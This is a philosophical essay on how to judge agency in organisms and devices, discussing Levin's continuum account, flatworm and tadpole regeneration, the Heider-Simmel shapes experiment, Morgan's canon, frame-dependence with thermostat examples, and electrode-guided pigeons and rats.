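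The evidence that the goal model suggested the experiment is mostly Levin's own account. He is well placed to know what prompted the work, but he accepts that researchers can explore his bioelectric hypotheses without accepting his claims about minds. Someone who thought only in terms of circuits could have tried the same treatments. Levin also calls the altered voltage pattern a false memory and says that it represents what should happen if the worm is injured. These descriptions fit the result but add no predictions to those of the circuit model.

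Levin's work on tadpoles is a better example of prediction. As a tadpole turns into a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws move to new places. His team made tadpoles with these organs in the wrong positions, on the hypothesis that the face could still reach its goal. If each organ made a fixed movement, the frogs' organs would also be misplaced, but the tadpoles tended to become largely normal frogs. The organs took unusual paths, sometimes overshot and came back, and stopped in the right places. Some feedback mechanism must produce this, but the researchers could make the prediction without knowing the mechanism, as long as they knew what a normal frog looks like.

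### Training a gene network

A gene regulatory network is a set of genes that switch one another on and off through their products. Biologists often assume that changing what such a network does requires altering its genes or the connections between them. Levin suggests trying to train it with combinations of stimuli instead. He reports that computer models of biological networks show several kinds of learning, including associative learning, in which a system starts responding to one stimulus after it has been paired with another, as when dogs salivate at a bell that used to accompany their food.

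Genes with fixed connections could do the same. In a hypothetical network, chemical A switches on a response gene, R. Chemical B switches on R only if a memory gene, M, is already on. M switches on when A and B arrive together, and then keeps itself on.

| Step | Chemicals added | Memory gene M afterwards | Does R respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | B | off | no |
| Training | A and B together | on | yes |
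| Test again | B | on | yes |

Adding A by itself and then B by itself would leave M off, so the pairing is what makes the difference.

Someone who knows the rules can predict every response of this network, so saying that "it has learned to associate B with A" adds no predictions. It also wrongly suggests that the network will gradually stop responding to B if B keeps occurring without A, as a dog stops salivating when it keeps hearing the bell without getting food. The network will respond to B forever because nothing switches M off. Researchers who study a computer model of a real network can similarly work out its responses from its equations.

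Thinking of the network as a learner can still help researchers decide what to try. With ten chemicals, each either present or absent, there are 1,024 possible combinations at each step and more than a billion sequences of three steps. Looking for learning by testing B, pairing it with A and testing B again takes only 90 trials, one for each choice of A and B. The learning hypothesis is therefore a good guide to the search, even though the equations already determine the results. Levin hopes that doctors could use the same idea to time pulses of a drug so that cells do not become used to it. But he reports learning in models, and living cells might behave differently.

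Even if living cells learned in this way, this would be evidence of memory rather than of a goal. Nothing in the pairing acts as a reward, and M does not make the network seek anything. Levin proposes a more relevant test, training tissues to grow a particular shape by rewarding them with nutrients or endorphins and punishing them with shocks. In 2022 his laboratory was still working on this. An experimenter could give one group of tissues nutrients whenever they grew towards the required shape, and a second group the same amounts at random times. A purely chemical effect of the nutrients should be similar in both groups. If tissues can learn from rewards, the first group should get closer to the shape.

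### What each kind of use supports

Of the three, successful prediction is the best evidence for agency, because it depends on what the system does. If the scrambled tadpoles had become scrambled frogs, the goal model would have failed, however much it had inspired the researchers. But a goal model's advantage can shrink when someone works out the mechanism. DiFrisco and Gawne think the advantage then disappears, and that talk of agency helps an experimenter only where nobody knows how the system works. This goes too far, because people can know a mechanism, as Dennett's chess programmers did, and still be unable to use it for prediction because the calculation is too long.

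A model that suggests a good experiment may be useful without being true. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) recommend goal explanations as shorthand and as a source of hypotheses, even for things they think are poor candidates for having goals. Saying that the heart is for pumping blood replaces a long physiological explanation, and evolutionary biologists have long reasoned about genes as if they were trying to multiply. If this kind of usefulness were enough to establish agency, hearts and genes would be agents too. Goal explanations can also mislead researchers. Biologists once believed that worker bees existed to serve their queen, which kept them from seeing that the workers collectively control her.

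Describing behavior in terms of a goal does not by itself support any conclusion about agency, since an observer can always find some goal that fits what has already happened. The description is more valuable if it also applies to new cases. Ball thinks that a virus pursuing a bacterium has a goal just as a fox pursuing a hare does, and he hopes that a general theory will explain what such cases have in common. That theory would do more than redescribe the two chases if biologists could use it to predict something about the virus from what they knew about the fox.

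Levin places systems on the continuum by a ratio that does not count whether a goal model inspired an experiment. His claim that the goal view led to the discovery of two-headed worms therefore gives biologists a reason to try goal models, but it is not evidence of where the worms belong on his scale. The lasting effect of the treatment is better evidence, because experimenters can change the worm's shape without knowing how its cells build a head. But describing the tissue as a circuit with two stable states gives them the same control, so this result does not show that they need a goal model.

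## The costs of attributing too much agency and too little

A biologist planning the next experiment on the two-headed flatworms still has to decide whether to take the idea of a stored goal seriously, and she could be wrong either way. If she looks for a goal that isn't there (a false alarm), she may waste months. If she dismisses a goal that would have predicted what the worm does (a miss), she may never try the treatment that would have worked. Critics of continuum accounts mostly worry about false alarms, partly because people are quick to see goals.

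### Two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed three groups of undergraduate women a film about two and a half minutes long. They made it by photographing cardboard shapes on a glass plate, moving them slightly between exposures. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and shuts like a door. The triangles collide several times, and the disc goes into the rectangle. The large triangle follows it in. The disc then gets out and leaves with the small triangle, and the large triangle breaks the rectangle's walls.

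The experimenters asked the first group, of 34 women, only to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 women told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, who runs into a room to get out of the way.

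The experimenters told the second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people, so the answers show how far viewers agreed but not what they would have seen unprompted. Thirty-five used a word such as "aggressive" or "mean" for the large triangle, and 33 said that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. The third group, of 44, watched the film backwards and answered some of the same questions. All but two described human actions, but their stories varied much more. One woman, for example, thought the large triangle was a prisoner whom the other two shapes had come to kill.

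These counts show how people describe moving shapes, which may differ from what they believe about them. The experimenters did not ask the women whether the cardboard had feelings, and one woman joked about whether to call the door a line. Heider and Simmel also used words like "fight" and "chase" to summarise the film, because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated to follow. A goal model shortens the description of this film because the experimenters moved the shapes in ways that resemble a fight and a chase. If the pieces were left on a table, the same model would wrongly predict that the large triangle would go after the disc.

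### How robust the effect is

Later experiments confirm that people see social life in moving shapes, but also that the tendency has limits. Marañes, Gutierrez and Serrano (2024), in *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution*, remade the film and showed it on ordinary screens and in virtual-reality headsets. They scored each description from 0 to 6 for how much social meaning it gave to the shapes. When viewers described what they saw, the average was 2.2 on the screen and 2.3 in the headset, and about half of their statements, such as remarks that the shapes were spinning, had no social content. When they watched again while imagining that the shapes were human, the averages rose to 3.5 and 4.2, though some of the rise may have come from seeing the film a second time.

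Varrier and Finn (2022), in *Seeing Social*, analysed a much larger set of answers, from 823 adults who each watched ten short animations and said whether the shapes were interacting mentally or moving at random, or said they couldn't tell. The test's designers meant five of the films to look social and five to look random. Viewers leaned slightly towards "social". According to The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of social animations don't always square with researchers' labels*, nearly all of them answered "non-social" for a film in which triangles moved in straight lines like billiard balls.

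A more recent experiment identifies one of the cues people use. In *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026) programmed one dot to pursue another while straying from the direct path by up to a set angle. The 312 viewers rated each film on a scale from "moving independently" to "chasing", and their ratings rose as the permitted angle shrank. In some films in a control experiment with 308 people, a dot pursued an invisible target while a second visible dot mirrored the target's turns, so the two visible dots still changed direction together. More direct pursuit did not raise the ratings of these films, and if anything lowered them slightly. Viewers were therefore responding to pursuit in particular and not just to coordinated movement.

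Varrier and colleagues told the viewers that the dots stood for children in a park, so the experiment tests when people see a chase between things they already regard as agents. Viewers who reported a chase were right in one respect, since the program did make one dot follow the other. They would have been wrong only if they had concluded that the dots felt fear or malice. On a continuum account, the most common false alarm may likewise be to attribute far too rich a mind to a system that does pursue something.

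One explanation of the tendency is that, for our ancestors, missing a predator was more dangerous than a false alarm. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026), a hypothesis paper about why people treat chatbots as if they had minds, summarises the idea. Someone who mistook a rustle in the grass for a predator lost a little energy, while someone who mistook a predator for the wind could die. Natural selection would then have favoured frequent false alarms, much as the makers of smoke detectors accept alarms set off by burnt toast. Evidence from other primates gives this explanation little support so far. *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes* (Schafroth, Basile and colleagues, 2021) reports that result for rhesus monkeys watching films of such shapes, although earlier research suggests that monkeys attribute basic goals to one another. Even if the explanation is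 right for humans, the tendency evolved in response to predators, and a biologist studying flatworms faces different consequences for a mistake.

### Morgan's canon

Researchers who study animal behaviour have long used Morgan's canon to avoid attributing too much to animals. The canon, named after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, is the rule that lower mental capacities should be preferred to higher ones when either would explain what an animal does. Suppose a dog fetches its lead whenever its owner puts on walking boots. The dog may have worked out that the owner intends to go out, or it may only have learned that boots come before walks. A scientist who follows the canon will attribute the behaviour to the learned association. She can still accept that dogs may recognise intentions, but she can't cite this behaviour as evidence that they do.

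An explanation that uses lower capacities can be more complicated than one that uses higher capacities, although people often defend the canon as a rule of simplicity. If the dog also fetches its lead when the owner picks up the keys, turns off the radio or says goodbye on the telephone, the scientist needs a separate association for each cue, whereas a single expectation that the owner is about to leave would explain them all. The reflex explanation of the maze behaviour had the same problem, because it needed a new clause for every obstacle. This gives some support to Levin's complaint that the canon provides no useful parsimony.

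A defender could reply that the canon corrects a bias in the observer. If people tend to see too much mind, a rule with the opposite bias could bring their judgements closer to the truth. But the size of the correction should match the size of the bias, and the bias that Varrier and Finn found was slight. Scientists who have trained themselves to avoid mental language may already have overcorrected. An experiment that separates the two explanations, such as putting on the boots when a visitor has just arrived for dinner, would help more than a general presumption in favour of either.

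The canon also requires ranking capacities, and it isn't obvious whether remembering where food is hidden ranks above or below recognising a companion's face. Levin denies that cognition forms a single ladder, but he can't object too strongly to the canon's ranking because he also ranks systems on his axis of persuadability.

### Teleophobia and anthropomorphism

Levin's main objection is that scientists who follow the canon guard against only one kind of error. He calls the reluctance to attribute goals "teleophobia" and argues that it produces Type 2 errors, in which real goals go undetected. He thinks these errors lead to huge missed opportunities in regenerative medicine, engineering and ethics. For example, someone who refused to treat a pigeon as a learner would still be trying to control it neuron by neuron rather than training it.

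The pigeon example shows how much can be lost by overlooking an ability to learn, but nobody doubts that pigeons learn. Whether a tissue or a network of genes can learn is disputed. A scientist who never tries to train a stone loses nothing, because a stone cannot learn. The claim that teleophobia is harmful therefore depends on how likely it is that these systems can learn, and the size of the possible loss does not make that any likelier.

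Levin goes further and writes that there is "no such thing as 'anthropomorphizing'". He reasons that humans have no unique essential property that people could wrongly attribute to agents that lack it. He allows exceptions only for "very rare trivial cases", in which someone credits a simpler system with human-level cognition.

This reasoning moves too quickly from the claim that agency is not unique to humans to the claim that it is present in everything we might describe. Kidneys are not unique to humans either, but it is a mistake to say that a jellyfish has them. Large errors are also possible on a continuum. There is no sharp line between warm and hot water, but 60°C is far too hot for a child's bath.

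The claim is also hard to reconcile with Levin's own warning against attributing "hopes and dreams to thermostats or simple AIs". Such attributions are anthropomorphism in the ordinary sense, and he evidently thinks they are common enough to need a warning. He also says that his framework works to reduce "profligate attributions of mental qualities", which it could hardly do if they were rare and trivial.

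Levin can be read more charitably as objecting only to treating anthropomorphism as a category mistake, as though human words could never apply to a cell in any degree. His warning about thermostats would then concern mistakes of degree. This reading makes the two passages consistent, but his claim loses most of its force against critics. A critic could still object that a biologist has greatly overestimated the degree of agency in a flatworm's tissue, and Levin would have to answer with experiments.

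### When testing for a goal is worthwhile

Whether to run those experiments depends on the losses from both errors. Suppose a biologist thinks there is a probability *p* that a goal model would predict a tissue's growth better than its rivals do. She would lose a month's work by looking for a goal that isn't there, and the equivalent of nine months by ignoring one that is. The expected loss is then 1 − *p* months if she tests the idea and 9*p* months if she ignores it, so testing has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above 0.1.

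| Probability that the goal model is better | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 |

In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a missed goal. This assumes that a test costs nothing when the goal model is right and never overlooks a real goal. If the month's work costs 1 unit either way, the threshold rises to about 0.11. If the test also overlooks a fifth of real goals, the threshold rises to about 0.14.

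The ratio between the costs matters much more. If a miss cost only 1 unit, the biologist should test only if *p* was above 0.5. If it cost 99, she should test if *p* was above 0.01. Levin's word "huge" could mean many ratios. A large enough imagined benefit can justify testing almost any idea, so a laboratory with a limited budget also has to compare possible tests with one another.

### Why a hypothesis worth testing may not be worth asserting

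Suppose the biologist has twenty tissues, each with a 0.15 probability of having goals in the relevant sense. On average, three will have goals and seventeen will not. On the original figures, the expected loss is 17 units if she tests all twenty and 27 if she ignores them all, so she should test them. But if she skipped the tests and announced that all twenty had goals, she would be wrong about seventeen on average.

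The harm that could come from overlooking an agent affects which hypotheses are worth checking, but it is not evidence for any of them. Similarly, a smoke alarm going off is a good reason to check the kitchen, but not to report that the house has burned down.

Asserting a claim can also do harm. Other laboratories may build on a false claim for years, while a true claim that waits for one more experiment loses only a little time. If publishing a false claim does 8 units of harm and holding back a true one does 2, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.8. Levin urges scientists to be comfortable with "testing out a theory of mind" on complex systems, and the calculation supports doing so wherever the odds and stakes are favourable. It doesn't support his proposal to drop the quotation marks from "it knows" before the results are in. Morgan's canon is also easier to defend as a rule about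 what scientists may claim than about what they may investigate.

Two good experiments can take a hypothesis from the lower threshold to the higher one. A probability of 0.15 means odds of 3 to 17. In the test with the mesh screen, a single detour had a probability of 90 per cent under the goal model and 10 per cent under the reflex model, so it was nine times as likely under the goal model. If an equally informative test of a tissue favours the goal model, the odds become 27 to 17, a probability of about 0.61. A second, independent result of the same kind raises the probability to about 0.93, above the threshold for making the claim. Both figures assume that the goal model has only one rival. A circuit model that predicted the same two results would lower the probability.

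## How the choice of boundary, variables and goals changes the verdict

Before testing her twenty tissues, the biologist had to decide where each one ended, what to measure, which shapes to count as goals and what kind of change to count as a response. These decisions made up her frame. A colleague with a different frame could run equally careful experiments and reach a different verdict. Abel and colleagues argue that every assessment of agency depends on such a frame, and conclude that a system has agency only relative to one.

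Abel and colleagues define agency by four conditions, drawn largely from those Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings (individuality), is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms (normativity), and adjusts its behaviour to pursue them (adaptivity). Abel and colleagues argue that applying each condition requires a choice that the system does not determine. If they are right, applying the full definition requires four such choices.

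### Four choices about a thermostat

A thermostat has a sensor and a switch. Someone assessing its agency could draw the boundary around those two parts, or extend it to include the boiler they control or the householder who sets the dial. The physicist Niels Bohr gave a similar example of a person holding a stick. The stick works like a longer arm when the person feels their way across a dark room with it, but it is part of the surroundings when they carve it.

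Whether the thermostat is the source of its own actions depends on which variables the assessor includes. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. The wall moves, but the movement started with the ball and its operator. The thermostat's case is less clear. Suppose a householder turns up the dial and the boiler comes on a minute later. The thermostat seems to have started the boiler if the account includes only the room's temperature, the switch and the boiler, but the householder seems to have started it if the account also includes the dial. Abel and colleagues cite a method for finding agents in causal diagrams, and its developers accept that the results depend on which variables are in the diagram.

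For normativity, their example is the broken thermostat, whose output is always "20°C". Anyone who denies that 20°C is its goal needs a principle for excluding such goals. One candidate is the test from the maze, that attributing a goal must help an observer predict what happens in new conditions. Suppose the broken thermostat runs an electric heater at constant power, which keeps the room 15 degrees warmer than the air outside. When it is 5°C outside, the room stays at 20°C, and an observer who saw only that day could not tell the broken thermostat from a working one. When it is −5°C outside, the room falls to 10°C, and when it is 12°C outside, the room reaches 27°C. A working thermostat with a strong enough heater would hold the room at 20°C on all three days. Attributing the goal of 20°C therefore helps an observer predict the room's temperature in new weather if the thermostat works,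 but not if it is broken.

Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in its behaviour count. A working thermostat turns the heater on when the room cools, which is adaptation on a generous standard but not on a stricter one that requires its rule to change. A thermostat that learned when the family was usually at home would meet the stricter standard, but not one that also required its method of learning to change. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

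### Agency as a manner of description

Rovelli (2020) concludes in *Agency in Physics* that agency is a way of describing events that leaves out some of the physical links. Air heats up when something compresses it, whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives the air down a mountainside. Someone studying only the air can treat both the person and the wind as agents, because the study begins with the push and ignores its cause. A physiologist who traced the push back through the person's muscles and nerves would be describing the same event without that starting point.

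In this wide sense, a meteorite that hits the Moon is an agent for anyone who studies only the Moon's surface. Rovelli distinguishes it from an "independent agent", which has internal workings too complex for us to reconstruct, such as a man deciding whether to open a door. Whether the man counts as an agent also depends on what the description leaves out, since a complete account of his particles would not contain a choice.

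But Rovelli also shows that the describer cannot make a choice appear in just any system. His simplest model of an agent is a hot object whose cooler surroundings have *N* parts. Occasionally the object passes a little heat to one of the parts, which selects one of *N* possible outcomes. Selecting one of eight produces log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of information. The selection is irreversible, so it must increase entropy, and the size of that increase limits how much information it can produce. If the object and its surroundings were at the same temperature, the limit would be zero and the object could not select anything. The describer decides to treat the energy of each part as a variable, but the temperature difference does not depend on the description.

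A hot object that warms its surroundings at random has no goal, so the model's notion of an agent is very different from Levin's or Dennett's. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, object that such a thin notion hardly differs from interaction. They require an agent to organise information from its surroundings and use it in later interactions. Whether something counts as an agent on their account still depends on how a physicist describes it. An agent must have parts, so an atom can qualify only if the physicist treats it as a composite rather than a single unit. They also count both an ant and its anthill as agents, depending on the scale.

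These two examples support frame-dependence less than they seem to. An atom has parts whether or not a physicist mentions them, so describing it as a unit just leaves them out. The ant and the anthill are different systems, so a biologist can call both agents without contradiction.

### One material, two computations

A harder case would be a single system that gives two observers different answers at the same time. Bongard and Levin (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, describe such systems as "polycomputing", meaning that one material provides the results of more than one computation in the same place at the same time. One of their examples is a material of only 30 parts that combines vibrations. At one frequency it computes AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. At another it computes XOR, which gives 1 only if the inputs differ. If both inputs are 1, an observer who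 measures the first frequency reads 1, and one who measures the second reads 0.

Bongard and Levin also describe a search through models of gene networks in which researchers tried every choice of three genes to serve as the two stimuli and the response in a conditioning experiment. The same network showed different kinds of memory depending on which genes they chose. From cases like these, Bongard and Levin conclude that biologists should stop asking what a system is *really* computing, and compare the observer's position to a frame of reference in relativity.

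Both examples still contain facts that the observers did not choose. Nobody can make the material compute XOR at the first frequency by deciding to read it that way. The gene networks are better evidence, because the researchers ran the same search on random networks and found far fewer cases of learning. If choosing the genes were enough to produce learning, the random networks should have shown it as often as the biological ones. Bongard and Levin themselves write that whether something is a computer in a given context is a question for experiments.

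Polycomputing shows how two verdicts could differ without either being wrong, but it does not directly show that agency depends on a frame, because a material that computes the logical function AND is not pursuing anything. A tissue's voltages might be best described as restoring a body shape, and its chemistry as keeping a salt concentration steady. Two biologists who each studied one of these would report different goals, and both could be right.

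### From needing a frame to choosing one arbitrarily

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary. This could mean that the system's behaviour does not determine the frame, so an assessor has to choose one, or that there is no good reason to prefer one choice to another. Their examples support the first meaning. The second would require an argument that all ways of selecting frames are equally good, which they do not give. They say it is unclear which principles for selecting frames are defensible, and, following Dennett, suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible one. If predictive power is a good reason for choosing a frame, then some choices are worse than others. For example, an assessor who drew a boundary around half of a thermostat and a picture hanging next to it would find it very hard to predict what this object would do.

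Some of Abel and colleagues' claims are also more modest than the title of their paper. They claim that two plausible sets of variables give opposite verdicts on the source of action in some cases, and on adaptivity for many systems. Neither claim implies that the verdict on every system changes between plausible frames, and a pigeon might count as an agent in every frame that anyone has a reason to use. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

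*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) studies programs that learn from rewards. Such a program often shrinks the image of a video game before processing it, and a researcher can count the shrinking as part of the program or as part of its environment. The program behaves identically either way, but the standard theory can give different results. Jiang's smallest example has two equally common situations and one possible action, which earns 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The program cannot distinguish the situations, so it always predicts a reward of 0.5.

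If the researcher treats the two situations as one, the prediction is correct on average, and the theory guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. If the researcher keeps them separate, the prediction is wrong by 0.5 each time, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25 and lowers the guarantee to 0.5 − 2√0.25, or −0.5. Yet the program earns 0.5 on average either way, since it has only one action. Jiang then constructs an analysis that guarantees 0.5 wherever the researcher draws the boundary.

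Abel and colleagues use Jiang's work to show that important quantities, such as the best policy, can change with the boundary. But Jiang also shows that the average reward a fixed policy earns from the usual starting conditions does not change. Anyone can estimate it by running the policy and adding up the rewards. So finding that one measure depends on the boundary is a reason to look for another that doesn't.

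Another objection, from *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), is that making boundaries depend on observers leads to an infinite regress. If an outside agent has to define the difference between a system and its environment, that agent needs a boundary too, and a further agent to define it. This is a problem for the view that boundaries exist only because someone draws them, but not for the weaker view that an assessor has to choose which boundary to study. A cell has a membrane before any biologist looks at it, but the biologist still has to decide whether to study the cell or the organ.

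Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system. They propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems respond to the current input and have no memory. Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules. In Class III systems, the rules change as a result of what the system has done. Only Class III systems can be agents, although belonging to the class does not guarantee agency.

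This classification still depends on a choice of frame. It counts a system as adapting only if the system changes its own rules, which is the stricter of the two criteria that divided opinion about the thermostat. A device's class also depends on how it is modelled. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang thermostat also works by switching fully on or off. In their simulation of a Class I thermostat, a regular external signal controls the switching, whatever the input. In a real house, the heater warms the room, and the warmer room makes the thermostat switch off. A modeller who includes this feedback could put the same device in Class II. Neither class qualifies as an agent, however, so the choice between them does not change that verdict.

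### Velocity and toxicity

Kagan and colleagues assume that a frame-dependent property cannot be an objective feature of a system. A defender of continuum accounts can reply that many ordinary properties are both relational and objective. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train passing a platform at 30 metres per second, the passenger's velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the platform. Both figures are correct whether or not anyone is watching.

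Toxicity is another example. Dogs break down theobromine, a substance in chocolate, much more slowly than people do, so an amount of chocolate that is harmless to a person can poison a dog of the same weight. The question of whether chocolate is toxic is incomplete until it names a species. The answer then depends on that species' metabolism, and a dog owner's opinion cannot change it. On this reply, "the thermostat is an agent" is also incomplete until it specifies a frame, and the completed statement is true or false in the ordinary way.

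The reply shows that a verdict can be relative to a frame without being a matter of opinion. But the comparison with velocity makes agency look more orderly than it is, because no known rule converts a verdict about agency from one frame to another. To convert the passenger's velocity from the carriage's frame to the platform's, we add 30. Observers can translate one another's measurements this way, and they all agree on the difference in velocity between any two passengers. With agency, if a biologist reports that a tissue is an agent when the boundary includes the surrounding fluid, a colleague who leaves out the fluid cannot work out their own verdict from that report. They have to go back to the data, which may not include the right variables.

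Toxicity is a closer comparison, because no exact rule converts the dangerous dose for a person into the dangerous dose for a dog. Agency could also lack a conversion rule and still be a matter of fact. The comparison works for choosing a boundary or a set of variables, which is like choosing a species because it picks out something in the world to study. But deciding which goals are meaningful, or which changes count as adapting, is more like deciding how ill a dog has to become before a dose counts as toxic. Two vets could agree about what happened to every dog and still set that threshold differently, and no further facts about dogs would show which of them was right.

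The relational reply therefore supports claims such as "this plant is an agent by this standard". It does not show that any one standard is correct, so it won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether the plant is an agent regardless of the standard used.

### Varying the frame

Since nobody can convert one verdict into another, an assessor has to try several frames and see what happens. The procedure is to write down the frame, change one choice at a time, and report the verdict in each case. The two thermostats can serve as an example. Suppose the assessor starts with these choices:

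- The boundary encloses the thermostat and its heater.
- The variables are the temperatures inside and outside and the heater's power.
- A goal counts if it predicts the room's temperature in new weather better than the assumption of constant power does.
- Any change in heating in response to the room counts as adapting.

| Change to the frame | Is the working thermostat an agent? | Is the broken one? |
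|---|---|---|
| None | yes | no |
| The boundary includes the householder | yes | yes |
| The only variable is the heater's power | no | no |
| Any goal that fits the behaviour counts | yes | no |
| Adapting means changing one's own rule | no | no |

When the boundary includes the householder, even the broken thermostat is part of an agent, because the householder opens a window when the room reaches 27°C and lights a fire when it falls to 10°C. This verdict applies to the larger system, so it is consistent with the verdict in all the other frames that the broken thermostat by itself is not an agent. The thermostat still isn't an agent if the observer may assign it any goal that fits its behaviour. The observer can then say that it aims to run the heater at constant power, but its output never changes, so it fails the condition of adaptivity. Assigning it the goal of 20°C is also not enough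 to make it an agent on the four-part definition.

The verdict on the working thermostat is less stable. The thermostat fails the test when the assessor records only the heater's power, but there is good reason to discount that frame, because the power rises and falls with no visible pattern until the assessor adds the temperatures, which make it predictable. Rovelli similarly describes the variables physicists use for large-scale events as ones whose behaviour they can roughly determine without bringing in others. Someone who prefers the less predictive frame would need to say what it offers instead.

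The verdict on a working thermostat also depends on what counts as adapting. The thermostat is an agent if responding to the room is enough, but not if it must change its own rule. Better data would not settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree about everything the device does. The assessor should therefore report the verdict under each definition, rather than a single "yes", which would hide this dependence.

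An assessor could still get a stable verdict by trying only frames that favor that verdict. To prevent this, the assessor can list the alternatives before seeing the results and ask a critic to add some. Each frame should be justified, for example by established use in the field or by success in predicting other systems. A frame invented afterwards to rescue a verdict needs independent support, just as an extra belief does when someone adds it to save a failed goal model.

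## How the observer's tools and purposes change the verdict

Two assessors can agree on every part of the frame and still reach different verdicts because one has better equipment. TAME places a system on the continuum according to the intervention that controls it most efficiently, which depends partly on what people have invented. A new instrument could therefore move a pigeon towards the clock end of the axis without any change in the pigeon. The objection is that a system's position on the axis then reflects the available technology at least as much as the system itself.

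### Whether a correct level can depend on the observer

Levin writes in the same paragraph that experiments must determine "the correct level of agency" for a system and that estimates of it are "observer-dependent (not absolute)". These statements are compatible if "correct" means correct for a particular observer. An experimenter who has birdseed but no electrodes can discover that training controls a pigeon better than any other method she has. Her result depends on her tools but is still a matter of fact, just as chocolate's toxicity depends on the species eating it but is still a matter of fact.

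But Levin also says that a theory of mind can improve prediction and control "by recognizing the true features" of a system. A true feature of a pigeon should not depend on the experimenter's equipment. In Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology*, the philosopher Matt Segall takes Levin to be an instrumentalist, someone who attributes agency wherever doing so helps with experimental predictions. An instrumentalist needs only useful descriptions, so on Segall's reading, Levin's position cannot support his remark about true features.

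Part of the trouble is that Levin's sentence about observer-dependence also says that future data may revise the estimates, which is a different claim. An estimate is revisable if later evidence can show that it was wrong, whereas it is observer-dependent if two observers can give different estimates and both be right. Surveyors have revised their estimates of many mountains' heights, though a mountain's height doesn't depend on who measures it. So when a new instrument changes a system's grade, it matters whether the old grade was wrong or was right for the earlier observer.

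### A cheap neural interface for pigeons

Levin groups pigeons with the systems that people control by training, and supports this by comparing the effort of training a pigeon to sort videos with the effort of steering its neurons. In an example with invented numbers, a pigeon watches 1,000 videos and pecks one button for dancing and another for martial arts. By chance it would get about 500 right. After 100 hours of training it gets 900 right, a gain of 400, or 4 per hour of training.

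Engineers could also reach 900 correct answers with a device that recognises the videos and drives the neurons behind a pigeon's pecking. Developing it would take ten million hours. If they fit it to only one pigeon, the gain is 0.00004 correct answers per hour of work. If they make a million copies, and each copy adds almost no work, the development time falls to about 10 hours per pigeon.

| Method | Hours per pigeon | Extra correct answers | Extra correct answers per hour |
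|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 400 | 4 |
| Device, one pigeon | 10,000,000 | 400 | 0.00004 |
| Device, a million pigeons | 10 | 400 | 40 |

The ratio for training stays at 4. The device's ratio exceeds that once engineers have fitted more than 100,000 pigeons with the device, and the rule then moves the pigeon away from the trainable animals and towards the clock. A particular pigeon would have less agency because enough people had bought the device for other pigeons.

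If a defender counts the full ten million hours of research for each pigeon instead of dividing them among many, because TAME counts knowledge as well as effort, then the research behind training should count too. As Levin points out, people have trained animals for millennia, and modern trainers use what earlier ones learned without having to repeat the work. His comparison leaves out that earlier work, though it includes brain research that nobody has done yet.

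A better reply is that the device recognises the videos and the pigeon only pecks where the device makes it peck. If the owner switches the device off, the bird goes back to about 500 correct answers, whereas a trained bird still gets 900 without its trainer. The ratio in the table doesn't reflect this difference because it counts correct pecks. The device doesn't change the pigeon's own ability to learn the task.

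A crude device similar to the imagined one may already exist. DroneXL (2026) reports that Neiry, a neurotechnology company in Moscow, claims to guide pigeons in flight through electrodes in their brains, without long training. The company is describing its own product, and it claims only to steer the birds, which still do the flying themselves.

### Rats with electrodes

Steering by electrode has a longer record in rats. *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (Talwar, Xu, Hawley and co-authors, 2002) describes a way for an experimenter to guide distant rats much as operators control "intelligent" robots. According to Science News' *Rescue Rat*, the researchers fitted five rats with brain electrodes and backpacks of electronics. As a rat came to a turn in a maze, one signal imitated a touch to the whiskers on one side. If the rat turned that way, a second signal stimulated a pleasure centre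 in its brain. Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control* adds that the experimenters could steer the rats from up to 500 metres away and send them into brightly lit open spaces that rats normally avoid.

When someone pressed a key, electrodes sent a signal to the whisker area of the rat's brain, and the rat turned left. The signal served as a cue and did not move the rat's legs. The rat followed it because doing so had led to a reward, so the electrodes had not turned the rat into something like a clock, even if it sounds that way. Talwar and colleagues described the procedure as conditioning, with the cues and rewards delivered inside the brain.

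Later research supports this description. *Motor Behavior Regulation of Rat Robots Using Integrated Electrodes* reports that experimenters could not be sure which way untrained rats would turn when the whisker area was stimulated. According to *A Novel Method for the Locomotion Control of a Rat Robot*, rats need one to two weeks to adapt to steering commands of this kind and then retraining every few days. Talwar had told Science News that his rats worked it out in 5 or 10 minutes, perhaps because the basic link between moving and reward is quicker to learn than reliable steering. Either way, a clock needs no retraining after a week of disuse. The guided rats therefore still belong with the trainable animals, and the electrodes are a more precise way of training them.

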